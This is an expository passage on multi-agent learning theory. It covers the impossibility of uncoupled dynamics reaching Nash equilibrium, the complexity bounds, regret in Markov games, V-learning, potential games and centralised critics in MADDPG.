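Let $x_i$ be the probability that player $i$ shows heads. Nobody can play a pure strategy in equilibrium, because the player who wants to differ from them would then do the opposite, the next player would do the opposite of that, and with three players in a circle the last one would end up matching. So everyone mixes, which makes sense only for a player who is indifferent between heads and tails. Player 3 is indifferent if $a_3(1-x_1)=x_1$, or

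$$x_1=\frac{a_3}{1+a_3}$$

Player 1's equilibrium strategy therefore depends on player 3's payoffs and not on player 1's own.

Now suppose that some uncoupled rule succeeds. In Jordan's game, the equilibrium is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. If $a_3$ is 1.5 instead of 1, the equilibrium is $(0.6,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, and player 1 has to stand still there. But player 1's payoff function is the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule moves player 1 in the same way in both. In Jordan's game, too, player 1 must stand still at $(0.6,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, although this is not an equilibrium of that game. The same argument works for any $y$ close to ½, with $a_3=y/(1-y)$, so that

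$$F^1(y,\tfrac12,\tfrac12;u^1)=0\quad\text{for all } y \text{ near } \tfrac12$$

This means that $\partial F^1/\partial x_1=0$ at the equilibrium. The same holds for players 2 and 3, so all three diagonal entries of the Jacobian are zero. The eigenvalues of a matrix have the same sum as its diagonal entries, so here they sum to zero. They therefore cannot all have negative real parts, so the equilibrium cannot be stable.

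Player 1 cannot correct its deviations because it cannot tell whether 0.6 is a mistake or the right strategy for a game in which player 3 has slightly different payoffs.

By varying $a_2$ as well, Hart and Mas-Colell showed that player 1 must also stand still whenever player 2 mixes evenly, whatever player 3 does. The Jacobian then has the form

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}0&c&0\\0&0&d\\e&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

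and its eigenvalues satisfy $\lambda^3=cde$. Three cube roots are evenly spaced around a circle in the complex plane, so unless they are all zero, at least one has a positive real part. For gradient play, in suitable units of time, $c=d=e=-1$ and the eigenvalues are $-1$ and about $0.5\pm0.87i$. The players spiral away from equilibrium even in continuous time, while in matching pennies they merely circle it.

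Hart and Mas-Colell also gave an example with two players, each choosing a point in a disc, so having three players is not essential. The eigenvalue condition matters more, because the proof does not exclude rules that approach equilibrium more slowly than exponentially.

### Missing information, not irrationality

Shapley and others had already shown that some learning rules fail to converge, but in those rules players respond to current play by roughly improving their payoffs. A less short-sighted rule might still have worked. Hart and Mas-Colell assumed nothing about the players' motives, so their result covers rules that sacrifice payoffs as well as rules that pursue them. In all of these rules, each player lacks information about the others' payoffs.

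The same information is enough to recognise an equilibrium and remain there, but reaching one takes more. Hart and Mas-Colell cite a result by Aumann and Brandenburger that rational players are in equilibrium if each knows their own payoff function and everyone's strategies. An uncoupled rule can use exactly this information.

This also explains why zero-sum games are easier. The proof changes player 3's payoffs without changing player 1's, which is impossible in a two-player zero-sum game because each player's payoffs are the negative of the other's. A player who knows the game is zero-sum can therefore work out the other's payoffs from their own. Uncoupled rules with guaranteed convergence exist for zero-sum games and some other special families, such as two-player potential games, in which a single function captures both players' incentives.

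### Memory and random search

Learners can also avoid the theorem by violating another of its conditions. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006), players move simultaneously in a repeated game, and they may experiment at random and remember recent rounds. If the game has a pure equilibrium, remembering the last two rounds is enough for them to reach one with probability 1.

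In one rule that works, each player repeats its last action if no player changed action between the last two rounds and its own action was a best response. Otherwise, it chooses at random. Once the players happen to play the same pure equilibrium two rounds in a row, they all stay there. At any other combination of actions, at least one player eventually switches and the search continues.

A one-round memory is not enough in general. A player whose last action was a best response has to repeat it, because it cannot rule out that play is already at an equilibrium, and in some games at least one player is always stuck this way. With a two-round memory, players can treat repetition as a sign that nobody wants to change actions.

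With $n$ players, two actions each and a single pure equilibrium, the rule above needs on the order of $4^n$ rounds, which is about a million for 10 players and a trillion for 20.

Foster and Young's regret testing extends random search to mixed equilibria. Each player picks a mixed strategy at random and keeps it for a long block of rounds, occasionally trying other actions. If another action would have earned noticeably more, the player picks a new strategy at random. Such rules can bring play close to equilibrium even if the players never see each other's actions. But if each of $n$ players has a one-in-ten chance of picking a suitable strategy, only one joint attempt in $10^n$ succeeds. Hart and Mas-Colell note that under an earlier rule by Foster and Young, play is near equilibrium most of the time but repeatedly moves away from it.

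Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026), in *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning*, found that memory also matters when strategies are quantum states. Memoryless rules fail even in a family of four games. A few classical bits of memory are enough for any finite family, but no finite memory is enough for the continuum of all pure single-qubit targets.

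### Anticipation works game by game

A learner can also remember the past without any randomness. In higher-order dynamics, a player has internal variables besides its strategy. For example, let $p$ be the list of what each of the player's actions would currently earn, and let $z$ follow $p$ with a lag:

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=\lambda(p-z)$$

If $\lambda$ is large, $\lambda(p-z)$ approximates the rate at which $p$ changes. The player responds to $p+\gamma\lambda(p-z)$ instead of $p$, which is a forecast of its payoffs a time $\gamma$ ahead. In discrete time, with suitable constants, the forecast becomes $2p_t-p_{t-1}$, the same extrapolation as in optimistic gradient play.

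Toonsi and Shamma (2023), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that in games built from pairwise interactions, for every isolated equilibrium in which all players use all their actions, some higher-order version of gradient play converges to it from nearby starting points. That version still converges if the payoffs change slightly. In a simulation of Jordan's game, play converged even though only player 1 used a forecast, a filtered version of the one above, while the other two followed plain gradient play.

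But they also proved that any linear rule of this kind that stabilises Jordan's game fails if one multiplies player 1's payoffs by a suitable constant. This is surprising, because multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive constant changes neither its best responses nor the equilibrium. In the simulated example, with $\lambda=50$ and $\gamma=5$, the eigenvalues of the linearised system solve

$$s^5+51s^4+50s^3+\mu(251s^2+51s+50)=0$$

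where $\mu$ is the constant. They all have negative real parts only if $\mu$ is between about 0.25 and 8. So measuring player 1's payoffs in cents instead of dollars would be enough to make the equilibrium unstable.

*Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2026) shows that higher-order uncoupled rules can learn a Nash equilibrium in finite games generally, as long as the equilibrium meets a regularity condition that almost all games satisfy. The result also holds for learners that see only the payoffs they receive. However, the paper constructs pairs of games for which no single higher-order rule can learn the fully mixed equilibria of both. Each player's update is still uncoupled, but its constants have to suit the game. The theorems give learners no method for finding these constants, so a designer who tunes them to a known game is supplying information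 that the players lack.

Some equilibria may not be worth stabilising. Two oncoming drivers are in equilibrium if both keep left or both keep right, but there is also a mixed equilibrium in which each picks a side at random. Toonsi and Shamma showed in 2023 that higher-order gradient play can converge to mixed equilibria like this one only if the learners are internally unstable. Such a learner can fail to settle on the best action even when its payoffs never change.

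### Aiming for correlated equilibrium

Learners that know only their own payoffs can do much better if they aim for a correlated equilibrium instead of a Nash equilibrium. A correlated equilibrium is a joint distribution of play from which no agent gains by deviating, even after learning which action the distribution assigns to it. This is stricter than a coarse correlated equilibrium, where agents must decide whether to deviate before they learn their assigned action. The traffic light from the earlier example meets the stricter condition because a driver who sees red would lose 10 by going, and a driver who sees green would lose 1 by waiting.

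Hart and Mas-Colell noted that several uncoupled procedures converge to the set of correlated equilibria in every finite game. They found it interesting that learners who don't know others' payoffs can reach an equilibrium based on coordination, but not a Nash equilibrium, which involves none. They suggested, half seriously, that coordination has to be in either the equilibrium concept or the learning process.

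The result gives a weaker prediction because it concerns only the record of joint play. Players who each follow their own average from that record can do much worse, as in the example of the drivers.

### How many rounds learning must take

Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016), in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, showed that for some games every uncoupled method is slow, even with unlimited memory, randomness and computing power. Replacing random search with a better uncoupled method therefore cannot make learning fast in every game.

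They used communication complexity, which measures how many bits people must exchange to solve a problem when each holds part of the input. Here, each player holds their own payoff function, and the goal is to find an $\epsilon$-equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than $\epsilon$ by switching strategies. Uncoupled learners exchange information only through play. In each round of a two-player game with $N$ actions each, a player's action conveys at most $\log_2 N$ bits, so if the problem requires many bits, it also requires many rounds.

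For some constant $\epsilon>0$, any uncoupled dynamics needs at least polynomially many rounds in $N$ to reach an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium in the worst case, in two-player games with $N$ actions per player. With $n$ players who have two actions each, it needs at least $2^{\Omega(n)}$ rounds. This exponential bound holds even if a small fraction of the players may act arbitrarily.

In the hard games, finding an equilibrium requires finding an approximate fixed point of a function $f$. Roughly, Alice earns more the closer her point $x$ is to Bob's point $y$, and Bob earns more the closer $y$ is to $f(x)$, so in equilibrium $x$ is close to $f(x)$. Babichenko and Rubinstein divided the description of $f$ between the two players' payoffs so that neither player can evaluate it alone. They also built $f$ so that finding such a point amounts to following a very long path to its end.

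Checking a proposed equilibrium is easier than finding one, because each player only has to report whether they would gain by switching. Rules that test strategies at random can therefore work, but they take a long time to find an equilibrium.

The two-player bound was initially weak because the exponent of $N$ was an unspecified small constant. *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds* (2018) raised it to nearly $N^2$, about as much communication as sending the entire payoff table. According to the paper, algorithms that look up payoffs one at a time also need nearly $N^2$ look-ups to find an approximate Nash equilibrium, but only about $N$ to find an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. Similarly, Babichenko and Rubinstein note that players with a fixed number of actions can find an exact correlated equilibrium with communication only polynomial in $n$.

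These communication bounds do not depend on any unproved assumption about computation. Results that do are more fragile. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many lower bounds on running time assume. But the communication bounds describe the worst case. If every player's payoffs have a short description, players can in principle communicate these descriptions through their actions, and the exponential bound doesn't apply.

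### A game whose equilibria form a loop

Suppose now that the players do know each other's payoffs and can compute anything they like. In *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues proved that for one game, no continuous, deterministic and memoryless rule converges to the Nash equilibria under a strong definition of convergence. In each cell below, the row player's payoff comes first.

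| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Row 2** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Row 3** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six of the nine cells are equilibria. A path starting at row 1 and column 1 visits them all by changing to column 3, then row 2, column 2, row 3, column 1, and finally back to row 1. At each move, the player who changes action is indifferent between the old and new actions, and every mixture of the two is also an equilibrium. The equilibria therefore form a closed loop with six edges in the four-dimensional space of mixed strategies.

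*Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026) gives a general argument that no rule can leave every equilibrium where it is and also, after enough time, bring all starting points as close to such a loop as one likes. Suppose a rule did both. The strategy space has no holes, so the loop is the rim of a disc inside it. After enough time, the rule would move the whole disc into a thin tube around the loop. The rim would not have moved, so it would still go once around the tube. But one could then slide the rim across the deformed disc and shrink it to a point without leaving the tube, which is impossible for a curve that goes once around.

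Milionis and colleagues used a definition of convergence based on chain recurrence. A point is chain recurrent if play that starts there can return to it with the help of occasional nudges, however small they have to be. They required the chain recurrent points to be exactly the Nash equilibria, which rules out cycles and near-cycles.

This requirement is stronger than ordinary convergence. Suppose a rule picks one equilibrium on the loop and heads straight for it, slowing to a stop whenever play is at any equilibrium. Every starting point leads to an equilibrium, so the rule converges in the ordinary sense. But tiny nudges can carry play from the target along the loop to the far side. One more nudge pushes it off the loop, and the rule takes it back to the target through the interior. The points on that path are chain recurrent but are not equilibria, so the rule fails the stronger test.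 Milionis and colleagues summarise their theorem as showing that any dynamics has starting points that do not end up at an equilibrium, which is too strong if it refers to ordinary convergence.

The game is also degenerate, meaning it depends on exact ties. A two-player game is nondegenerate if no mixed strategy that uses $k$ actions has more than $k$ pure best responses. Here, all three columns are best responses to row 2, which is a single action. Almost all games are nondegenerate, and Milionis and colleagues constructed a rule that passes their test for every nondegenerate game.

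The impossibility result depends less on ties if the target is the set of all approximate equilibria. In the game above, this set is a thickened loop, which causes the same difficulty and keeps its shape when the payoffs change slightly. The result therefore covers a set of games with positive measure, for $\epsilon$ up to about 0.09 with payoffs scaled to between 0 and 1. It still applies only to rules whose chain recurrent points are exactly the approximate equilibria, so it does not exclude rules designed to reach just one of them.

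Soleymani and colleagues also found loops of equilibria in zero-sum games whose payoffs are not linear in each player's own strategy. They considered first-order equilibria, where no player can improve their payoff, to first order, by a small change in strategy. In one game with quadratic payoffs, where each player chooses three numbers between 0 and 1, these equilibria form a six-edge loop and an isolated point. The obstacle still applies to momentum and optimistic methods with finite memory if they must stop at every equilibrium and attract play to the entire set of equilibria. The result does not cover randomised or discontinuous methods, or methods that converge to one selected equilibrium.

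### Is computing a single step the obstacle?

Convergent rules exist for almost all games, but nobody uses them. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) argue in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that the obstacle is the difficulty of computing even one step. They call a rule locally tractable if one can compute its next move from any strategy profile in time polynomial in the size of the game.

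The simplest convergent rule moves straight toward a chosen equilibrium, so the equilibrium lies on the line from the current point in the rule's direction. Biggar and colleagues showed that finding an equilibrium on a given line takes only polynomial time. Computing the direction efficiently at a single point would therefore be enough to solve the game efficiently, which would imply P = PPAD. PPAD is the class of search problems that reduce to finding a Nash equilibrium, so P = PPAD would mean that they all have polynomial-time algorithms, which most researchers doubt.

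A more elaborate rule divides the strategy space into slabs. Players in each slab move toward that slab's equilibrium, and their paths bend near the boundaries to keep the motion continuous. If the rule were locally tractable, one could test whether a game has only one equilibrium by picking a random point and checking whether its direction of motion leads straight to an equilibrium. If the game has several equilibria, the bending almost certainly prevents this. The test would be an efficient randomised algorithm for an NP-hard problem, which would imply NP = RP.

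These two results concern particular rules. For rules in general, Biggar and colleagues state an Impossibility Conjecture: if a locally tractable rule converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game, then P = PPAD. The converse is true, because finding equilibria quickly would make the straight-line rule tractable. If the conjecture holds and P ≠ PPAD, no efficient, continuous rule of this kind would always converge, even if learners shared all their payoffs.

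The conjecture does not follow from the known hardness of finding equilibria, because each step could be easy to compute even if the number of steps is exponential. Biggar and colleagues proved a weaker version for rules with a measure of progress that always improves when play is not at equilibrium. If both the rule and the measure could be computed efficiently, PPAD would equal its subclass CLS, which researchers also consider unlikely.

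They also explain why the full conjecture may be hard to prove. A natural strategy is to treat the unknown rule as a black box, ask for its next step at polynomially many points, and compute an equilibrium from the answers. But an adversary could answer with extremely small steps of a standard learning rule, which the questioner could have computed without help. Biggar and colleagues showed that if P ≠ PPAD, then in some games these answers do not lead the questioner to an equilibrium, yet the adversary can still complete them into a rule that converges everywhere.

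The conjecture appears to be open as of early December 2026. Soleymani and colleagues discussed the paper in November without mentioning a resolution. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an October list of AI-generated results in theoretical computer science and related fields, includes a theorem about PPAD but nothing that settles the conjecture.

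## What becomes harder when actions also change the state?

Learners that know only their own payoffs cannot always find a Nash equilibrium, but in one-shot games they have an easier alternative. If each keeps its average regret low, the empirical distribution of their joint actions approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. Low regret is much harder to achieve in Markov games, where actions also affect the next state.

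### Why low regret in every state is not enough

In a one-shot game, a deviation is a single action, and many simple algorithms keep regret against every action low whatever the co-players do. If the players instead repeat a Markov game in episodes of $H$ steps, the same argument works if we treat each complete policy as one action, but there are far too many policies. With two actions, ten states and ten steps, there are $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) deterministic Markov policies, which depend only on the state and the step. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) points out that running an ordinary no-regret algorithm over all policies would take an intractable amount of data and computation.

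A natural shortcut is to run a separate no-regret algorithm in each state. Suppose the learner starts each episode by trying either the front door or the side door of a room. If the door is open, the learner and a co-player play matching pennies inside. In the first half of the episodes, the co-player leaves the front door open 90% of the time and the side door open 10% of the time, and shows heads inside. In the second half, the co-player swaps the percentages and shows tails.

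A learner that mixes evenly between heads and tails inside the room earns 0 on average. Always showing heads or always showing tails would also have earned 0 if we count all episodes equally, so the learner has no regret in the room. But the policy "front door, then heads" would have earned 0.9 per episode in the first half and −0.1 in the second, an average of 0.4, and "side door, then tails" would also have averaged 0.4. The first policy would have entered the room mostly in the first half, and the second policy mostly in the second half. To have low regret against both policies, the learner needs low regret in the room under two different weightings of the same episodes.

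Yorulmaz and colleagues express this exactly. With rewards instead of costs, the regret against an alternative policy $\mu$ is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{\tau}d_t^{\mu}(\tau)\,g_t^{\mu}(\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is a history within an episode, and $g_t^{\mu}(\tau)$ is how much the learner would have gained in episode $t$ by following $\mu$ for one step at $\tau$ and then returning to its own policy. The weight $d_t^{\mu}(\tau)$ is the probability that $\mu$ would have led to $\tau$ in that episode. Every weight is 1 in a one-shot game, but in a Markov game the weights differ between alternative policies and change as the co-players learn, and the learner does not know them.

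### Opponents that can do anything

In *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022), a learner in a two-player zero-sum game tries to do as well as the best fixed policy in hindsight. If it sees the opponent's actions but not the policies behind them, its regret can grow in proportion to the number of episodes, up to about $2^H$ episodes. This can happen in a game with a constant number of states and actions, even if the opponent never changes its policy and the learner is compared only with Markov policies. Because the opponent's policy depends on the history of the episode and its moves determine every second state, the opponent can simulate an environment with hidden variables, and some such environments take exponentially many episodes to learn. This lower bound on regret is only a factor of $H$ weaker if the opponent picks at random from $H$ Markov policies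 in each episode.

If the opponent reveals its policy after each episode, regret of order $\sqrt K$ over $K$ episodes is possible when either the comparison includes only Markov policies or the opponent uses only a small set of policies. Without either restriction, the exponential bound applies again. Liu and colleagues prove this with a game that has one state and two actions, where the learner scores 1 if it matches the opponent's final move of the episode. The opponent draws a new random sequence of moves for each episode, so any learner wins half the time on average. With $H=21$, there are about a million possible openings of 20 moves, and hardly any repeat within 1,000 episodes. A policy chosen in hindsight can therefore match each opening to the final move that followed it and win nearly all 1,000 episodes.

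Even when a learner needs few episodes, the computation may be infeasible. Suppose that the learner knows the game, its regret is measured only against Markov policies, and its opponent reveals its policies and draws them from a small known set. Liu and colleagues proved that even then, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee regret that grows as $K^{1-\delta}$ for any fixed $\delta > 0$, unless randomised algorithms can efficiently solve every problem in NP.

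### When everyone runs the same algorithm

To reach an equilibrium, learners need low regret only against each other, not against every possible opponent. Foster and colleagues proved that, in general, no efficient algorithm gives every player low regret when they all run it independently. Two of their three results depend on PPAD, the class of search problems that reduce to finding a Nash equilibrium. Each of these problems also reduces to finding the end of a path in an exponentially large graph, or an end of another path, given the start of the first path and a quick way to compute each point's neighbours.

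| Players | Policies they may play | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Markov | PPAD ≠ P | No polynomial-time algorithm gives every player low regret |
| 3 | Any, including history-dependent | PPAD is not contained in RP (problems with efficient randomised algorithms) | The same |
| $m$ | Any | None, but the game is unknown | Low regret takes at least $2^{\Omega(m)}$ episodes |

The first two results hold even if the designer knows the game, and all three hold even if one program controls all the players. The remaining restriction is that the players randomise independently of each other in each episode.

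The proof uses low regret to find Nash equilibria. Roughly, the players play a one-shot game many times within each episode. Suppose an algorithm produces a list of $T$ policy combinations with low regret. A player who knows the list can watch the early moves of an episode, work out which combination is in use, and best-respond from then on. Identifying the combination takes on the order of $\log T$ steps. Because regret is low, this deviation gains almost nothing, so play must usually already be close to a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, and one can find an equilibrium by searching the list. The argument fails if $T$ is exponential in $H$, because the episode then ends before the player has identified the combination.

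The deviation relies on memory, so the result might not hold if regret is measured only against Markov policies. Foster and colleagues credit Erez and colleagues with an efficient algorithm for this case. But Yorulmaz and colleagues report that the algorithm's guarantee covers only games where players affect each other's losses but not the transitions, and they list the general case as an open problem.

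### Independent learning at an exponential price

In September 2026, Yorulmaz and colleagues gave an algorithm that works in every general-sum Markov game without any communication or shared randomness. In each state and at each step, a player makes an optimistic update, using the values of its actions in the previous episode. The updates are smaller at earlier steps. With $T$ episodes, the step size at step $h$ is proportional to

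$$T^{-\alpha_h},\qquad \alpha_h=\frac{3(H-h)+1}{3H+1}$$

For $H=10$ and a million episodes, this factor is about 0.64 at the last step and 0.000004 at the first. Early moves determine how often the players reach later histories, so if the early policies change slowly, the unknown weights $d_t^{\mu}$ also change slowly. The later policies can then adapt to fairly stable weights.

After $T$ episodes, the record of play is a coarse correlated equilibrium up to an error of order $T^{-3/(3H+1)}$, even against history-dependent deviations. At $H=10$ the exponent is $-3/31$, so halving the error bound takes $2^{31/3}\approx1{,}290$ times as many episodes, compared with about 2.5 times as many at $H=1$.

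This version assumes that after each episode, players learn the exact value of every action in every state. In a second version, players see only their own states, actions and costs, and they hold their policies fixed for blocks of episodes to estimate the values. Estimation adds only polynomial factors, but it requires that every state be reached with at least some minimum probability whenever all players explore a little.

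With discounting, the players can ignore the distant future. For a fixed discount factor and target error $\epsilon$, they need to consider only about $\log(1/\epsilon)$ steps, so the number of episodes grows like $(1/\epsilon)^{O(\log(1/\epsilon))}$. This growth is quasi-polynomial, meaning faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential. Even so, with $\gamma=0.9$, costs of up to 1 per step and $\epsilon=0.1$, the players have to consider 51 steps, and the formula requires more than $10^{66}$ episodes. In simulations of four small games, the error fell within 1,000 updates, so the worst-case formula is a poor guide to easy games.

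Yorulmaz and colleagues also proved a lower bound of a matching type, under an assumption called "ETH for PPAD". The bound is that for every fixed discount factor, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find such an equilibrium to inverse-polynomial accuracy, as a mixture of polynomially many independent policy combinations. The assumption is that the path problem above takes time exponential in the size of its description. This implies the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis, because one can rewrite the path problem as a satisfiability problem of about the same size. OpenAI announced a disproof of the ordinary hypothesis in October 2026, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, so ETH for PPAD fails as stated. The lower bound would still follow if the path problem took time $2^{n^{1-o(1)}}$ for descriptions of size $n$, which is a slightly weaker assumption,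 but a sufficiently fast satisfiability algorithm would refute that too. The PPAD-hardness results of Foster and colleagues do not depend on either assumption.

### V-learning and its shared index

Players can avoid the exponential cost if they share some randomness after learning. In *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu et al., 2021), each agent keeps one value $V_h(s)$ for each state and step. It chooses actions there with an adversarial bandit algorithm, which keeps regret low even if payoffs change arbitrarily. After the $t$th visit, with reward $r$ and next state $s'$, the agent updates

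$$V_h(s)\leftarrow(1-\alpha_t)V_h(s)+\alpha_t\big[r+V_{h+1}(s')+\text{bonus}_t\big]$$

where the bonus encourages exploration. A table of Q-values for joint actions would need $10^{10}$ entries per state for ten agents with ten actions each, but V-learning needs only one value per state and step. It finds an $\epsilon$-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium in about $H^5SA/\epsilon^2$ episodes, up to logarithmic factors, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ is the largest number of actions that any one agent has.

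To play the equilibrium, the agents draw a random past visit to the current state and all use their policies from that visit, rather than their final policies. In the next state, they draw again, but only from visits before the episode of the visit they just drew. Whatever route a deviating player takes to a state, the draw uses the weights under which the bandit algorithm kept regret low there, which solves the problem of the two doors.

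All the agents have to draw the same visit, so they need a shared random index. If they drew separately, their actions would no longer be correlated, as when two drivers ignore a traffic light and each decide at random whether to go. In two-player zero-sum games, though, the players can draw separately and still play an approximate Nash equilibrium.

Foster and colleagues note that their theorem also applies to the policies that V-learning uses during training. If PPAD ≠ P, these policies do not guarantee low regret, so agents that learn while deployed may do badly until they stop learning and switch to the policy that V-learning outputs.

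More coordination can make learning faster still. In *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (Yorulmaz and Basar, 2025), all players follow a common scheme based on value iteration, and the error falls in proportion to $\log T/T$.

### Equilibria in stationary policies

V-learning's output is unwieldy because it depends on the history and on a stored record of training. A stationary policy, which always uses the same action probabilities in the same state, would be much simpler. But *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) proves that finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard, even with two players, a constant discount factor and a constant error. This holds if the equilibrium must prevent players from gaining by deviating, whatever the starting state. If the condition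 applies only on average over starting states, hardness at constant error depends on a conjecture called "PCP for PPAD".

Their hard games are turn-based, so only one player's action matters in each state. This leaves nothing to correlate, and every coarse correlated equilibrium yields a Nash equilibrium. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, showed that the hardness does not depend on this link to Nash equilibria. The problem remains hard when both players affect the rewards but one controls all the transitions, even with two actions each. In these games, no-regret learning becomes efficient if the players can draw one common random seed at the start and use it throughout.

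Equilibria are easier to find when policies can also depend on the step number. If the players know the game, they can compute an equilibrium by working backwards from the last step. If they don't, an algorithm by Daskalakis and colleagues learns one from polynomially many episodes, though it needs shared randomness during learning as well.

### Counting the co-player's reaction

Ordinary regret holds the co-players' behaviour fixed, which is why an agent that always defects against tit-for-tat has none. Policy regret instead compares the agent's return with what it would have earned if it had used another policy from the start and the co-player had reacted to that. Let $f_t$ be the rule that determines the co-player's policy in episode $t$ from the learner's policies so far, and let $V$ be the learner's expected return. Policy regret is

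$$\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[V\big(\pi,f_t(\pi,\dots,\pi)\big)-V\big(\pi^t,f_t(\pi^1,\dots,\pi^t)\big)\Big]$$

For the agent that defects against tit-for-tat for 100 rounds, policy regret is $300-104=196$.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, studied when policy regret can be low. If the co-player has unlimited memory, it can punish the learner forever for its first policy, and policy regret may grow in proportion to $T$. If its memory is limited but its rule changes over time, learning can take exponentially many episodes. Even a fixed rule with a short memory does not guarantee low regret, because the co-player might cooperate only in response to one particular policy. In the earlier example, the learner would have to try up to $10^{30}$ policies to find it.

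Policy regret of order $\sqrt T$ is possible if the co-player is also consistent, meaning that its behaviour in a given state and step depends only on what the learner's recent policies do in that state and step. The learner can then apply what it has observed there to any policy that makes the same choice. Nguyen-Tang and Arora consider this assumption natural for self-interested co-players. But it excludes some co-players that plan ahead, since they may change their behaviour now because of what the learner will do in a later state. The algorithms also search the learner's whole set of policies, so they reduce the number of episodes needed but not the amount of computation.

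### Zero-sum and potential games

Independent learning works in two important families of Markov games. One is two-player zero-sum games, where every state has a single equilibrium value at each step, so the players can work backwards and treat the next state's value as part of the payoff. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Bai, Jin and Yu, 2020) presents an early version of V-learning that finds an approximate Nash equilibrium in about $H^6S(A+B)/\epsilon^2$ episodes, where $A$ and $B$ are the players' numbers of actions. Any algorithm needs at least about $H^3S(A+B)/\epsilon^2$. The paper also shows that finding a best response to a fixed, history-dependent opponent can be computationally harder than finding an equilibrium. It is as hard as learning parity with noise, which researchers believe has no efficient solution.

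The second family is Markov potential games. In these games, all players share a function $\Phi$ such that whenever one player changes policy, that player's expected return changes by exactly as much as $\Phi$ does, from every starting state. The simplest case is a game in which all players receive the same reward. If each player follows the gradient of its own return, together they follow the gradient of $\Phi$, so they don't cycle as they do in matching pennies. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021) proved in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* that independent policy gradient reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium in a number of steps polynomial in $1/\epsilon$.

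Leonardos and colleagues also found that a Markov game need not be a potential game even if the payoffs in each state form one. Suppose two players each show heads or tails in the first state and receive nothing there. If the faces match, they move to a state where the first player gets 1. Otherwise, they move to one where the second player gets 1. Each state is a potential game because its payoffs don't depend on the players' actions, but the game as a whole is matching pennies, which is not a potential game.

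Plain gradient learning can be slow because the gradient in each state is proportional to how often the players visit it (*Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, 2022), so they learn little about rarely visited states. Natural policy gradient removes this factor and amounts to running multiplicative weights in each state. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) proves that the last iterate of natural policy gradient converges to a Nash equilibrium if the step size is small enough. *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (2023) reduces the number of iterations needed from order $1/\epsilon^2$ to order $1/\epsilon$, the same as for a single agent. This result requires exact values for the current policies, and the rate depends on how much better the best action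 is than the alternatives.

The equilibrium the players reach may still be poor. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, notes that noisy independent learners tend to settle on the equilibrium that is safer when the others' behaviour is uncertain, even if another equilibrium would give everyone a higher reward.

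## How do deep multi-agent methods cope with a moving target?

Most guarantees for independent learning apply to small tables of states and actions. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the tables with neural networks. Researchers have developed several practical remedies for the nonstationarity that remains, each of which holds fixed something that would otherwise change as the co-players learn.

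A moving target causes two problems. A learner's estimates go out of date, and even learners with perfect estimates may keep adapting to each other without ever converging. Most deep methods deal with outdated estimates, and fewer address the failure to converge.

### Critics that take everyone's actions as input

An actor-critic method trains two networks, an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates the return of each action. Training adjusts the actor towards actions with high estimates. The agent needs only the actor after training, so the critic can use information that the agent will not have then.

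Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, used this freedom in an algorithm called MADDPG. Each agent has a centralised critic $Q_i(s,a_1,\dots,a_N)$, whose input includes the actions of all $N$ agents. Given those actions, the transition law does not depend on anyone's policy:

$$P(s'|s,a_1,\dots,a_N,\pi)=P(s'|s,a_1,\dots,a_N,\pi')$$

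for any joint policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$. If both robots push the heavy door, it opens, however rarely the other robot pushes.

The values still move, though. The program trains the critic towards the target

$$y=r_i+\gamma\,Q_i(s',a'_1,\dots,a'_N)$$

where $a'_j$ is what agent $j$'s policy would do next. Suppose there is a second heavy door behind the first, with a reward of 1 behind it. If both robots push at the first door, they always reach the second. But being there is worth 0.9 while the other robot pushes nine times in ten, and only 0.2 once it pushes two times in ten. Papoudakis and colleagues write that each agent in MADDPG perceives the environment as stationary, which is true of the transitions but not of the values.

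The agents also have to act without the critic. In matching pennies, a perfect centralised critic is the payoff table, which never changes. But to choose between heads and tails, the learner has to average that table over the opponent's current strategy. This gives the same gradient as plain gradient play, so the players' strategies still cycle.

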